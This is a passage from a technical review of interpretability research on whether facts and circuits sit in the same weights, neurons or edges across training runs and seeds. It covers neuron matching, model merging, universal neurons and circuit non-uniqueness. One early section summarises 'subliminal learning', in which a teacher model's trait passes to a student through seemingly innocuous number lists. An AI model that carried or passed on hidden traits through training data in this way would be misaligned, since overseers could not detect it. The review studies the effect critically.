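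Comparing which weights changed would probably not be enough to show that two runs store a fact in the same parameters. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks* found that the number of changed weights depends mainly on how unfamiliar the training text is. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers changed about 9% of the weights, while DPO on unfamiliar data changed about 93%. A model would be unlikely to write an invented fact, so training on one could also change most of the weights. If each run changed 93% of them, the two sets of changed weights would have a Jaccard overlap of about 87% by chance, so researchers would have to compare the largest changes or their directions.

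### A trait passed on through lists of numbers

A shared starting point may also affect what a model learns from its training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. When asked, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. The effect appeared when the teacher and student shared an initialization, but not when they were built on different base models.

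If the numbers contained an ordinary message about cats, a student with different initial weights should have been able to learn it too. One proposed explanation is that a model cannot make some words or numbers more likely without also affecting unrelated ones, so a student that learns to favour the teacher's numbers would also favour "cat". These links would differ between models with different initial weights, so the same numbers would not have the same side effect.

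In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect to be fragile in models with public weights. They fine-tuned students with LoRA, in which a setting called the rank limits how many separate patterns each added table of weights can combine. In the test with a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers at rank 4, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% for the original model. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. Without the standard instructions it had seen during fine-tuning, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 13% of its answers.

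The paper's title claims more than these experiments can show. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not test whether LoRA was responsible there because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. They also did not test whether a shared initialization is necessary, because they studied only teachers and students built on the same model.

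They found that the seed used to generate the teacher's numbers mattered much more than the training seed. At ranks below 64, a single pattern in each added matrix was enough to produce most of the effect. Such a pattern generally changes almost every weight in the matrix slightly, so comparing which weights changed would not reveal it.

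## Models trained from scratch with different seeds

Models trained from different random weights are harder to compare than fine-tuned copies of one model because neurons with the same number don't correspond. Researchers have to work out which parts of one model match which parts of the other. The models may also have learned different facts, so the first step is to check which facts they have in common.

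### Whether the models know the same facts

Van der Wal and colleagues found an agreement of about 0.5, measured as Cohen's kappa, between Pythia models pretrained with different seeds. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 after some 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and fell to its final level by step 10,000. If each question has four possible answers and the models choose them equally often, two models agree on 25% of the questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 62%. Some of the answers they agree on will be wrong, so the share of questions that both get right is lower.

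Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar fall in agreement when they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of five versions of each model. Untrained models agree because they all give every token about the same probability. By about step 256 they have learned how common each word is, and they agree on that too. Then they begin to use the context, and their predictions move apart until about step 2,000, even though each model gets better at predicting text. After that, versions of the larger models slowly become more alike, but versions of the smallest hardly do. On rare words, the trained models differ more than the untrained ones did.

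Agreement was strong for words that the trained models predicted with very high probability. It was weaker, and roughly constant, for words with a probability of one half or less. The facts that Bayazit and colleagues searched for in GPT-2 small typically had probabilities between about 1 in 50 and 1 in 500. If GPT-2 behaves like Pythia in this respect, separately trained versions of it could assign widely different probabilities to these facts.

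A comparison of where facts are stored would be more reliable if it used only facts that every version completes with a probability well above one half. Neither study of Pythia reports agreement for individual facts, so it isn't clear how many facts meet this condition.

### Reordering the neurons of a layer

A feed-forward layer with two inputs, three neurons and one output shows how much permutation symmetry can disturb a comparison by position. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results and applies the function σ, which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The table shows two versions of the layer, with the value of each neuron when the inputs are 1 and 3.

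| Position | Model 1: incoming weights | Value | Outgoing weight | Model 2: incoming weights | Value | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 3 | 3 | 2, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 0 | −2 | 0, 1 | 3 | 3 |

The output of model 1 is 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 0 × (−2) = 11. Model 2 adds the same three products in a different order, so it also outputs 11, and the two models' outputs are equal for any other input. This requires the incoming and outgoing weights to be reordered in the same way. Reordering only the incoming weights of model 1 would give 0 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 3 × (−2) = 0.

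No weight in model 1 equals the weight at the same position in model 2. If a fact depends on the neuron with incoming weights 0 and 1, a perfect search would select neuron 2 in model 1 and neuron 3 in model 2, so the two masks would have a Jaccard overlap of zero.

The 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small have so many possible orders that the number has more than 9,000 digits, and training from random initial weights is equally likely to produce any of them. If a mask selects 150 of these neurons, and a second model has the same neurons in a random order, the corresponding mask in the second model will share only about seven positions with the first. This is a Jaccard overlap of 2.5%, the same as two unrelated masks of this size would have on average. Comparing weights by position across pretraining seeds is therefore meaningless until the neurons have been matched.

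### Attention heads and the residual stream

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes other changes that leave a transformer's function intact. The attention heads of a layer can appear in any order, because the layer adds up their results. Within each head, the query and key tables affect the output only through their product, so doubling every weight in one and halving every weight in the other doesn't change the output. More generally, one table can mix its numbers in any reversible way if the other undoes the mixing. The same is true of the value table and the table that writes the head's output.

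Matching heads across models is therefore not enough to match the weights inside them. This matters for the masks of Bayazit and colleagues because they were densest in the value tables of a few attention heads, where a weight in one model need not have a counterpart in another.

The residual stream has a similar freedom. Before each part of a layer reads from this list of numbers, the model rescales it to a standard size. If we treat the list as an arrow in space, the rescaling in one common method, RMSNorm, depends only on the arrow's length. Rotating an arrow doesn't change its length, so a rotated residual stream works equally well if every table that reads from it or writes to it is rotated too. One model could record (3, 4) where another records (5, 0). GPT-2 uses a slightly different method, but its weights can be rewritten so that the same argument applies.

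Neurons, by contrast, cannot rotate into one another, because σ acts on each separately. So a neuron in one model can have an exact counterpart in another even if none of its weights do.

### How researchers match neurons

In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, Verma and Elbayad (2024) match neurons by their activity. They run both models on the same text, record every neuron's value at every token, and calculate the correlation between each neuron in one model and each neuron in the same layer of the other. They then solve an assignment problem to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose three neurons in each model have these correlations.

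| | Model 2, neuron 1 | Model 2, neuron 2 | Model 2, neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, neuron 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Model 1, neuron 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model 1, neuron 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Taking the highest correlation first would pair neuron 1 in the first model with neuron 1 in the second. That would leave the first model's neuron 2 with a partner whose correlation is 0.2, for a total correlation of 1.8. The best pairing instead matches neuron 1 with neuron 2, neuron 2 with neuron 1, and neuron 3 with neuron 3, for a total of 2.3. Standard algorithms find the best pairing without trying every order. The researchers then reorder the second model's neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, so they can compare the two models position by position.

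For attention, Verma and Elbayad find the best pairing of features within every possible pair of heads, then use the scores of those pairings to match the heads. The residual stream needs a single feature order for the whole model because every layer adds its output to the same vector. They point out that this constraint leaves less room to find a good match.

The other common approach, which *Git Re-Basin* (2022) made widely known, compares weights instead of activity and needs no text. It looks for the order of neurons that makes the two models' weights as similar as possible. Reordering one layer's neurons also rearranges the next layer's weights, so solving for all layers together is impractical. The method instead solves an assignment problem for one layer at a time and keeps the others fixed (*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, 2025).

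Both approaches pair every neuron with one in the other model, even if it has no real counterpart there, so a pairing alone is not evidence that the two models work alike.

### Merging models after matching

One way to test a matching is to average the two models' weights after matching and check whether the resulting model still works. The two versions of the three-neuron layer compute the same function and both output 11, but averaging their weights position by position without matching gives a layer that outputs 5.25. After matching, the two versions have identical weights, so their average also outputs 11.

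For real models, researchers try the full range of mixtures and measure the loss barrier:

B = max over λ of { L(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − [λL(θ₁) + (1 − λ)L(θ₂)] }

θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two models, L is the loss, and λ runs from 0 to 1. The barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture does worse than the corresponding average of the two original losses. A barrier of zero means that the model keeps working all the way from one set of weights to the other.

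*Git Re-Basin* achieved this for separately trained image networks, but according to *Mode Combinability* (2023), only in those with one kind of normalization and 16 or 32 times the usual width. Later work removed the restriction on normalization. Transformers were harder to align in this way. Verma and Elbayad tested ten pairs of MultiBERTs, versions of BERT-base trained with different seeds, and found barriers that were consistently lower than with plain averaging but did not disappear.

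Theus and colleagues went further by allowing the residual stream to rotate and by learning the matching. Their learned method starts from the weight-based matching and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the loss of mixtures of the two models. They tested it on small image transformers and on two six-layer GPT-2-style language models.

| Matching method | Barrier, image models (CIFAR-10) | Barrier, language models |
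|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| By activity | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| By weights | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only in the residual stream | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

If the two language models have equal losses, a barrier of 4.35 means the worst mixture has about 77 times their perplexity. The best matching reduces this factor to about 1.5, but only the image models reached a barrier of zero.

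The learned method mainly adjusted the rotation and left the pairs of neurons and heads from weight matching essentially unchanged. Weight matching may have already found good pairs, or the learned method may have failed to find better ones because it started from those pairs.

*How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) applied the same matching methods to small GPT-2 models trained from scratch and found that higher learning rates tended to lower the barrier. No mixture had a lower loss than the original models. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), reordering entries reduced the barrier between two models with about 10 million weights from 1.68 to 0.66. Also allowing entries to change sign, so that +3 in one model can correspond to −3 in the other, reduced it to 0.42. These models had trained for only 1,000 steps,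 and the paper does not claim a full correspondence between large models.

None of these experiments tested particular facts. The barrier is an average over ordinary text, so it can stay low even if a merged model has lost many facts that both original models knew. The average perplexity of the model that Merullo and colleagues edited has the same limitation. A few neurons may also correspond closely between two models even when the barrier is high.

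### Comparing layers through the vocabulary

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar et al., 2022) avoids the problem of rotated residual streams by translating weights into the vocabulary that the models share. Each model's embedding table assigns every token a list of numbers in the residual stream. Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by this table gives a score for every token, which shows roughly which words the neuron makes more likely.

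For example, suppose the residual stream has two entries, and "Paris" is represented by (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in another. A neuron with outgoing weights (2, 0) in the first model and a neuron with outgoing weights (0, 2) in the second look unrelated because the dot product of their weights is zero, but both give "Paris" a score of 2.

Dar and colleagues applied this to pairs of MultiBERTs. They correlated the two models' translated weights, averaged the strength of the correlations for each pair of layers, and then matched each layer in one model to one layer in the other. Layers tended to match the layer at the same depth, for both feed-forward and attention weights. Without the translation, the matches looked random.

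The averages cover whole layers, so the result shows that layers at the same depth deal with similar vocabulary but doesn't show whether they contain the same neurons. The translation is also imperfect. When the researchers used it to pass activity from GPT-2 medium into the last layers of a smaller GPT-2 model trained to classify film reviews, only 3 of 11 attempts did clearly better than chance, with about 70% accuracy.

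Still, the approach suits facts well, because recalling a fact means predicting a particular word. A neuron that makes "Dublin" more likely would be recognizable in any model with the same vocabulary, wherever it is in the network.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for individual neurons with close counterparts in other models. They took five versions of GPT-2 trained with different seeds and ran them on 100 million tokens. For each neuron *i* in one version, they calculated an excess correlation:

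ϱᵢ = average over the four other models of (highest ρᵢⱼ − highest baseline correlation)

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the activity of neuron *i* in one model and neuron *j* in the other. The baseline replaces the other model's neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. Subtracting it shows how much more closely neuron *i* matches actual neurons than random mixtures of them. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

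In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this standard, or about 1.3% (the paper prints 1.23%). The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Because the score is an average over four models, a universal neuron does not need a close match in each one. But for universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, the best of the four correlations exceeded the worst by only 0.105 on average. A neuron's best match also tended to be at a similar depth.

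*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search at three points in the training of GPT-2 small. The universal share rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% three quarters of the way through. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one point were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold. At the last point, it would have been 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6.

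Many of the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined respond to a particular word, a letter, a position in the text or a grammatical feature. Some respond to broader topics, including three that are most active on places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. One neuron in GPT-2 medium makes numbers between 1700 and 2050 more likely, which would help the model produce dates in general but not recall the date of a particular event. Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether removing such neurons makes a model lose particular facts.

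Nandan and colleagues removed universal neurons, but they measured the effect on ordinary text. The model's predictions changed substantially, and removing the neurons in the first layer had a disproportionately large effect. Gurnee and colleagues had found the neurons that respond to single words mainly in the first two layers, so the universal neurons that matter most may be those that help recognize words.

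Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, barely changed the predictions. That result needs independent confirmation. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model, Lo and colleagues roughly halved a task score by removing a random half of the neurons.

If few neurons recur across seeds, few facts are likely to depend on the ones that do. Dai and colleagues found about four neurons per fact in BERT. If each fact in GPT-2 small also depended on four neurons, and these were as likely to be universal as any others, only about 16% of facts would involve even one universal neuron. Neurons that matter for facts could recur more or less often than average.

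### The same features in different arrangements

Two models can learn the same features and still have few universal neurons if each neuron takes part in several features and the models group those features differently. Suppose one model has a neuron for features 1 and 2 and a neuron for features 3 and 4, while the other has a neuron for features 2 and 3 and a neuron for features 4 and 5. Each neuron then shares one of its two features with its best match in the other model. If the features are equally strong and uncorrelated, the correlation between the matched neurons is 0.5, which is too low for them to count as universal even before subtracting the baseline.

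*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) showed in toy models that such differences do arise in training. The researchers trained small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and then reconstruct them, with two networks of each size starting from different initial weights. The weights of such a network show directly which features each neuron helps represent, so the researchers could compare how the two networks arranged the features both had learned. For nearly every neuron, the correlation with its best match in the other network was below 0.5.

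They then trained sparse autoencoders to separate the features again and compared these features instead of neurons. Agreement rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, perhaps because the two smallest networks shared few features to begin with. Image networks trained from different seeds showed a similar increase in agreement in their deeper layers.

If language models arrange facts in this way, matching neurons one to one would miss much of what the models have in common. Two models could both have a feature for "capital of Ireland" but spread it over different groups of neurons. Comparing features might show this similarity, although training the autoencoder also introduces variation.

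### Large-scale organization

Broader patterns seem to recur more reliably than single neurons. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used four different seeds to train a model with 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward parts. For each head and each token in a text, they measured whether small changes to the head's weights that made the model worse overall also made that token less likely. This gave 16 numbers per token, which they used to draw a map that placed tokens with similar numbers close together.

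The maps had much the same layout in all four models, despite some differences. Word endings, numbers, brackets and repeated sequences each appeared in about the same region of every map. But this is weak evidence about location, because renumbering the heads would not change the distances between tokens, so the maps can look alike even if different heads are responsible in each model. In the most closely studied model, a single direction accounted for about 95% of the variation, and it mostly reflected the average over all heads. The models may therefore be similar mainly in which tokens they treat alike.

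Researchers can also identify a component by what it does. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that help distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word. In "marinated lamb", such a head directs attention from "lamb" to "marinated". Two heads in the third layer of Pythia-14M became more attentive to such cues as the model got better at telling meanings apart, and removing the identified heads made it worse at this. The researchers repeated their analysis of how this behaviour develops on all of the model's seeds. Searching for a particular behaviour avoids having to match every component, but linking a word to its neighbour is a far more general function than storing a fact.

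### Locating one fact in several models

None of these studies locates a particular fact in several models trained from scratch, matches the models' neurons and then compares the locations. There may be no published study that does, although what one would need already exists.

An experiment could use the eight versions of Pythia-410M that trained normally. Researchers would choose facts that every version completes with a probability well above one half in several wordings. In each version, they would search for the neurons behind each fact, repeating the search with several seeds. They would check that each resulting mask suppresses its own fact and spares others, then measure how much the repeated masks for the same fact overlap. That overlap is roughly the most they could expect between masks from different models.

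Researchers could also locate neurons by attribution or with the method in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026). That method uses prompts about different attributes of an entity, such as a person or place, to find neurons tied to it. It then checks whether the same neurons respond to other names for the entity, misspellings and other languages.

Next, the researchers would match the neurons of each pair of models on text that does not mention the chosen facts. If the text included those facts, the matching could pair neurons only because both respond to them, and some of the overlap would come from the matching itself. They would then translate each mask into the other model's numbering and compare the following overlaps.

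| Masks compared | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Same fact, same model, different search seeds | Shows how repeatable the search is |
| Same fact, different models, matched neurons | Measures whether the location recurs |
| Different facts, different models, matched neurons | Shows how much overlap has nothing to do with the fact |
| Same fact, different models, neurons paired at random within each layer | Gives the chance level |

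The third comparison is essential because in GPT-2 small, masks for different facts overlapped about as much as repeated masks for the same fact. If matched masks overlapped by 20% for the same fact and 19% for different facts, the models would share some generally important neurons but no location for the fact. If the overlap for different facts were only 5%, the 20% would be good evidence of a shared location, especially if masks from repeated searches in one model overlapped by only 30%.

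Removing neurons would be an even more convincing test. Researchers could find the mask for a fact in one model, translate it to another model and remove the corresponding neurons there. If this suppressed the same fact more than masks translated from other facts did, the correspondence would extend to what the neurons do, not just their positions in a list.

The test could fail because of a poor matching between neurons. To check for this, the researchers could first translate masks for behaviours that depend on universal neurons, such as predicting a year. If those masks worked in the second model but the masks for facts did not, the matching would be good enough for at least some neurons, and it would be more plausible that the models store facts differently. It would then be worth trying sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, because both models might contain the same features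 for a fact but arrange them differently.

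## Several different subnetworks for one behaviour in one model

Within a single model, every neuron and connection keeps its number, so renumbering cannot explain why two searches select different parts. The model might have several mechanisms for one behaviour, or the searches might find different pieces of the same mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how different two working subnetworks can be by penalizing a search for reusing any part an earlier search had selected.

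They wanted to test an assumption they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis, that each function of a language model has one privileged mechanism, or nearly so. They think researchers rely on it whenever speaking of "the" circuit for a task or judging a method by how small a circuit it finds.

### A search that avoids its earlier answers

Chen and colleagues select edges instead of weights. An edge connects one component, such as an attention head, to a later component that takes its output as input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the query, key and value inputs of each head count separately. The researchers test a set of edges, called a subgraph, by running the model with all other edges set to zero.

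Their main task is to choose the right name to end a sentence. The answer is "Anna" after "Anna and Tom went out. Tom gave a ring to". The model scores a point if it gives "Anna" a higher probability than "Tom", so guessing would score 50%.

The search gives each edge *e* a score lₑ and turns it into a zero or a one with the same noise and threshold that Bayazit and colleagues use for weights. It then lowers this loss:

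L = L_fidelity + λₛL_sparsity + λ_cL_complete + λₒL_overlap, with L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ)

The fidelity term rewards subgraphs that give the right answer on their own, the sparsity term favours subgraphs with fewer edges, and the completeness term favours subgraphs whose removal makes the model fail. The overlap term sums only over edges that earlier searches selected, so it grows with the expected number of reused edges. |E| is the number of edges in the model.

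The table compares a pair of subgraphs found with this penalty to a pair found by ordinary searches with different random starts. The chance figures are calculated from the sizes.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in each subgraph | 897 and 971 | 1,158 and 1,289 |
| Accuracy of each subgraph alone | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Shared edges | 292 | 96 |
| Shared edges, by chance | 27 | 46 |
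| Jaccard overlap | 18.5% | 4.1% |
| Jaccard overlap, by chance | 1.5% | 1.9% |

Chen and colleagues describe 4.1% as close to chance, although it is about twice the chance level. They also warn against treating an overlap of about 20% between ordinary searches as a sign of stability, because those searches are not designed to look for alternatives.

The penalized subgraphs look more alike when compared by whole components. They share 64% of their attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but each contains about 70% of all components, so we would expect an overlap of about 54% by chance.

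The results were similar on eight other tests, seven of grammar and one of completing code documentation. Overlap between the two subgraphs for each test ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and every subgraph scored at least 91% on its own. A smaller set of experiments on Pythia-160M showed the same pattern. None of the tests involved recalling facts.

### Twenty subgraphs with a small common core

The researchers repeated the penalized search twenty times for each task. On the name task, the subgraphs averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one subgraph, only 11 (0.15%) appeared in all twenty.

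Overlap tends to shrink as more sets are compared, so a very low overlap among twenty sets is unsurprising. Twenty random sets of this size would together cover about 14,300 edges and would almost certainly have no edge common to all twenty. The searches therefore kept selecting from a limited pool of edges, even though the penalty discouraged this.

The 11 shared edges score over 90% on their own. The 900 or so other edges in each subgraph, which vary from search to search, add less than ten percentage points. Jaccard overlap doesn't reflect this difference in importance because it counts every edge equally.

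Chen and colleagues then reduced the core to three edges, which on their own still scored 86.7%. These edges run from the input to the first layer's feed-forward block, from that block to the value input of an attention head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output. Removing them from the other subgraphs lowered those subgraphs' average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded them found no subgraph that scored above 80%.

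The researchers argue that whether the three edges look like a privileged mechanism depends on how they define the task. They split the sentences by whether the right name comes first, as in the example above, or second, and searched each half separately. In both halves, the search found accurate subgraphs without the three edges.

However, each half is an easier task. If the right name always comes first, a subgraph can succeed by choosing the first name, without detecting which name the sentence repeats. The alternatives may therefore not do what the original subgraphs do.

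*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also found that variants of one task can need different circuits. In 86 of 136 pairs of variants, one variant's circuit worked for the other but not vice versa. So two searches may find different circuits because their examples contain different mixtures of variants.

Removing any one of the core's three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. The three edges form a chain, and removing one edge already breaks it, so the damage from removing a second must involve other paths that these edges feed.

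### Whether the intact model uses the alternatives

A search that has to avoid subgraphs it already found may turn up ones that could do the task but that the intact model doesn't rely on. Chen and colleagues tested for this by removing each subgraph from the full model. Accuracy fell to 46.2% when they removed one of the two penalized subgraphs and to 45.8% when they removed the other. They conclude that both are causally relevant and active when the model runs normally.

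This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the completeness term favours edges whose removal breaks the task. In addition, all twenty subgraphs in the series contain the three edges whose removal alone lowers accuracy to 31%. Removing any of the subgraphs would therefore probably break the task, whether or not its other 900 edges matter.

The two penalized subgraphs also do not behave like independent copies. The second scores 100% alone, but the model fails when the first is removed, even though 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges remain. The second subgraph must depend on some of the 96 shared edges, or the rest of the remaining network must interfere with it. A better test would remove only the edges that the first subgraph does not share with the second.

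Chen and colleagues distinguish their result from backup components, which earlier studies had found in GPT-2 and other models. A backup attention head does little until researchers ablate the main heads, and then performs part of their function. In the similar "hydra effect", later layers compensate for the removal of an earlier component.

For example, a main head might add 3 to the right answer's score while its backup adds nothing, and the backup might add 2 once the main head is removed. Two mechanisms that work side by side might instead add 1.5 each, whether or not the other is present. Measuring the contributions in the intact model would distinguish these cases. Running a subgraph alone does not, because it switches off about 96% of the edges, and damage that heavy could itself activate backups.

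### Disjoint groups of neurons in factual questions

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides the closest test on facts. It uses questions that need two facts, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In three models with one to two billion weights, Yavuz selected 12 feed-forward neurons per question and set them to the values they have when the model answers only the first step ("France"). This made the first-step answer score higher than the final answer ("Paris") on 28 of 32 questions. Randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

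Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Such subsets need not be separate mechanisms, because the neurons' effects were close to additive. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2.5, any six neurons reverse it, so the group splits into two halves that are each sufficient. If the lead is 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, so any two sufficient subsets must overlap.

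The results fit this account. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer's lead was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data and treats the pattern as exploratory.

Yavuz also found disjoint subsets for 8 of 10 questions in a simpler test on capital cities. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and Yavuz found no evidence that this signal carried information about the particular city.

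### Why many subgraphs could give the same answer

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for low overlap. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's scores for possible answers, two subgraphs with the same total are interchangeable. For example, two edges that contribute 1 and 4 have the same total as two different edges that contribute 2 and 3. The number of possible subgraphs grows very quickly with the size of the model, so many should have nearly the same total.

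Their proof considers all subgraphs with *s* of the model's *E* edges. A subgraph's total effect is a list of *D* numbers, one for each answer score on each prompt. The proof divides the possible totals into at most K bins, so that any two in the same bin differ by at most δ in each number:

K ≤ (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

B is the largest effect that any edge has on any score, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. V is the maximum number of subgraphs that overlap a given one by more than a chosen limit. If the number of subgraphs divided by K exceeds 1 + V, at least one bin contains two subgraphs that overlap by no more than that limit.

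The proof assumes that effects add up linearly and ignores the rescaling of the residual stream. It also assumes that cutting the model down to a subgraph changes its scores by less than half the right answer's lead. The conclusion depends heavily on this last assumption, because the counting argument shows only that two subgraphs resemble each other, and both could be equally bad at the task.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. In the simplified graph used for the proof, GPT-2 small has 13 edges per layer, or 156 in total, so it has at most 2¹⁵⁶ subgraphs. With 156 prompts and one score per prompt, dividing each score into just two bins gives 2¹⁵⁶ bins overall. The graph in the experiments has many more edges, but each added prompt multiplies the number of bins. Subgraphs with low overlap can exist even when this condition fails, so the experiments are better evidence for them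 than the theorem is.

### Different edges, same computation

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in the prompt, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. In each model, they ran three searches for each of four word-frequency ranges, from common to rare, and three for a mixed control.

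The circuits for common and rare words contained different edges, but edges selected for only one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues call the apparent separation between common and rare words phantom specialization.

As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules that depended on different components. The same tests detected this difference, so they can find separate mechanisms when these exist. The researchers caution that they did not look for specialization within components or at particular positions in the text.

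They also found that a common test can make circuits look much better than they are. The test keeps every outgoing edge of each selected component, rather than only the selected edges, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits may therefore both pass because of edges that neither search selected.

### Thousands of defensible settings

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about function. The study is pre-registered, so Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment. It searches for circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of choices from published software, including the search objective, the values that replace removed edges, the measure of success and the random seed.

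Only 7,561 of the settings produced a circuit, and just over half of these used the same measure of success. Pairs of circuits had a median overlap of 4% and a mean overlap of 14%. Mahale calculates that two circuits of the median size, 200 edges, would overlap by 0.31% by chance. The reported ratio of about 45 times chance matches the mean, while the median is about 13 times chance.

Differences in size explain much of the low median. The circuits contained between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges cannot overlap one of 10,000 by more than 0.1%. According to the published counts, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, so those pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, even if the smaller circuit lay entirely within the larger. Comparing circuits of equal size would better test whether the searches agree.

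Mahale tested whether the circuits are functionally interchangeable by comparing which prompts each one got right. Their agreement was almost exactly what would be expected by chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.015). Mahale takes this as evidence that the searches do not merely select different versions of one mechanism.

But the smallest circuits were only about 51% accurate. Circuits that cannot do the task are bound to disagree, so their disagreement is not evidence of different mechanisms. The low agreement among the larger, more accurate circuits, where kappa never exceeded 0.047, is stronger evidence. The comparison is meaningful only if every circuit was tested on the same prompts.

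The seed was among the least influential choices, but here it only selects the prompts. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement that a company might file with a regulator, for example that the behaviour depends on a few components in late layers. Two settings gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Fixing the seed lowered this rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the measure of success lowered it by about 14 points.

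These figures are for the statements, so they do not show how much the seed affects the overlap between edges. We can also infer little from them about the search seeds of Bayazit and colleagues, which determine the noise in a mask search. The study covers one model and one task, and a planned repeat on Pythia-160M had not yet been run.

### Non-uniqueness and noisy estimation

If two searches find different subnetworks, the data may support several answers equally well, or the searches may be imprecise estimates of a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the first possibility in networks trained on simple logical functions, which were small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could also have several valid interpretations. Collecting more data would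 not remove this ambiguity.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much each edge's effect varies across prompts in GPT-2 small. When they calculated the effects exactly, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With a fast approximation that many circuit searches use, it often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but slowly. If the standard deviation equals the mean and the prompts are independent, the average has an error of about 10% with 100 prompts and 1% with 10,000. Edges whose average effect is near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

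The researchers tested this by resampling the prompts 100 times, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 56% across three models and three tasks. Overlap was about 79% when they generated new sets of prompts and 80% when they paraphrased the originals. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if overlap under resampling exceeds 80%.

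They stress that instability does not prove non-uniqueness, because some of it may come from too few prompts or from the approximation. They also note that weighting important edges more heavily might reveal a stable core with a changing periphery. Chen and colleagues' twenty subgraphs, which share 11 edges, look much like this.

### Keeping only the parts that survive resampling

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the unstable parts of a circuit. The method deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, runs an ordinary circuit search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit if the search selects it in a large enough share of the runs, such as 95%. If a component is neither selected nor rejected consistently enough, the method abstains and leaves it out.

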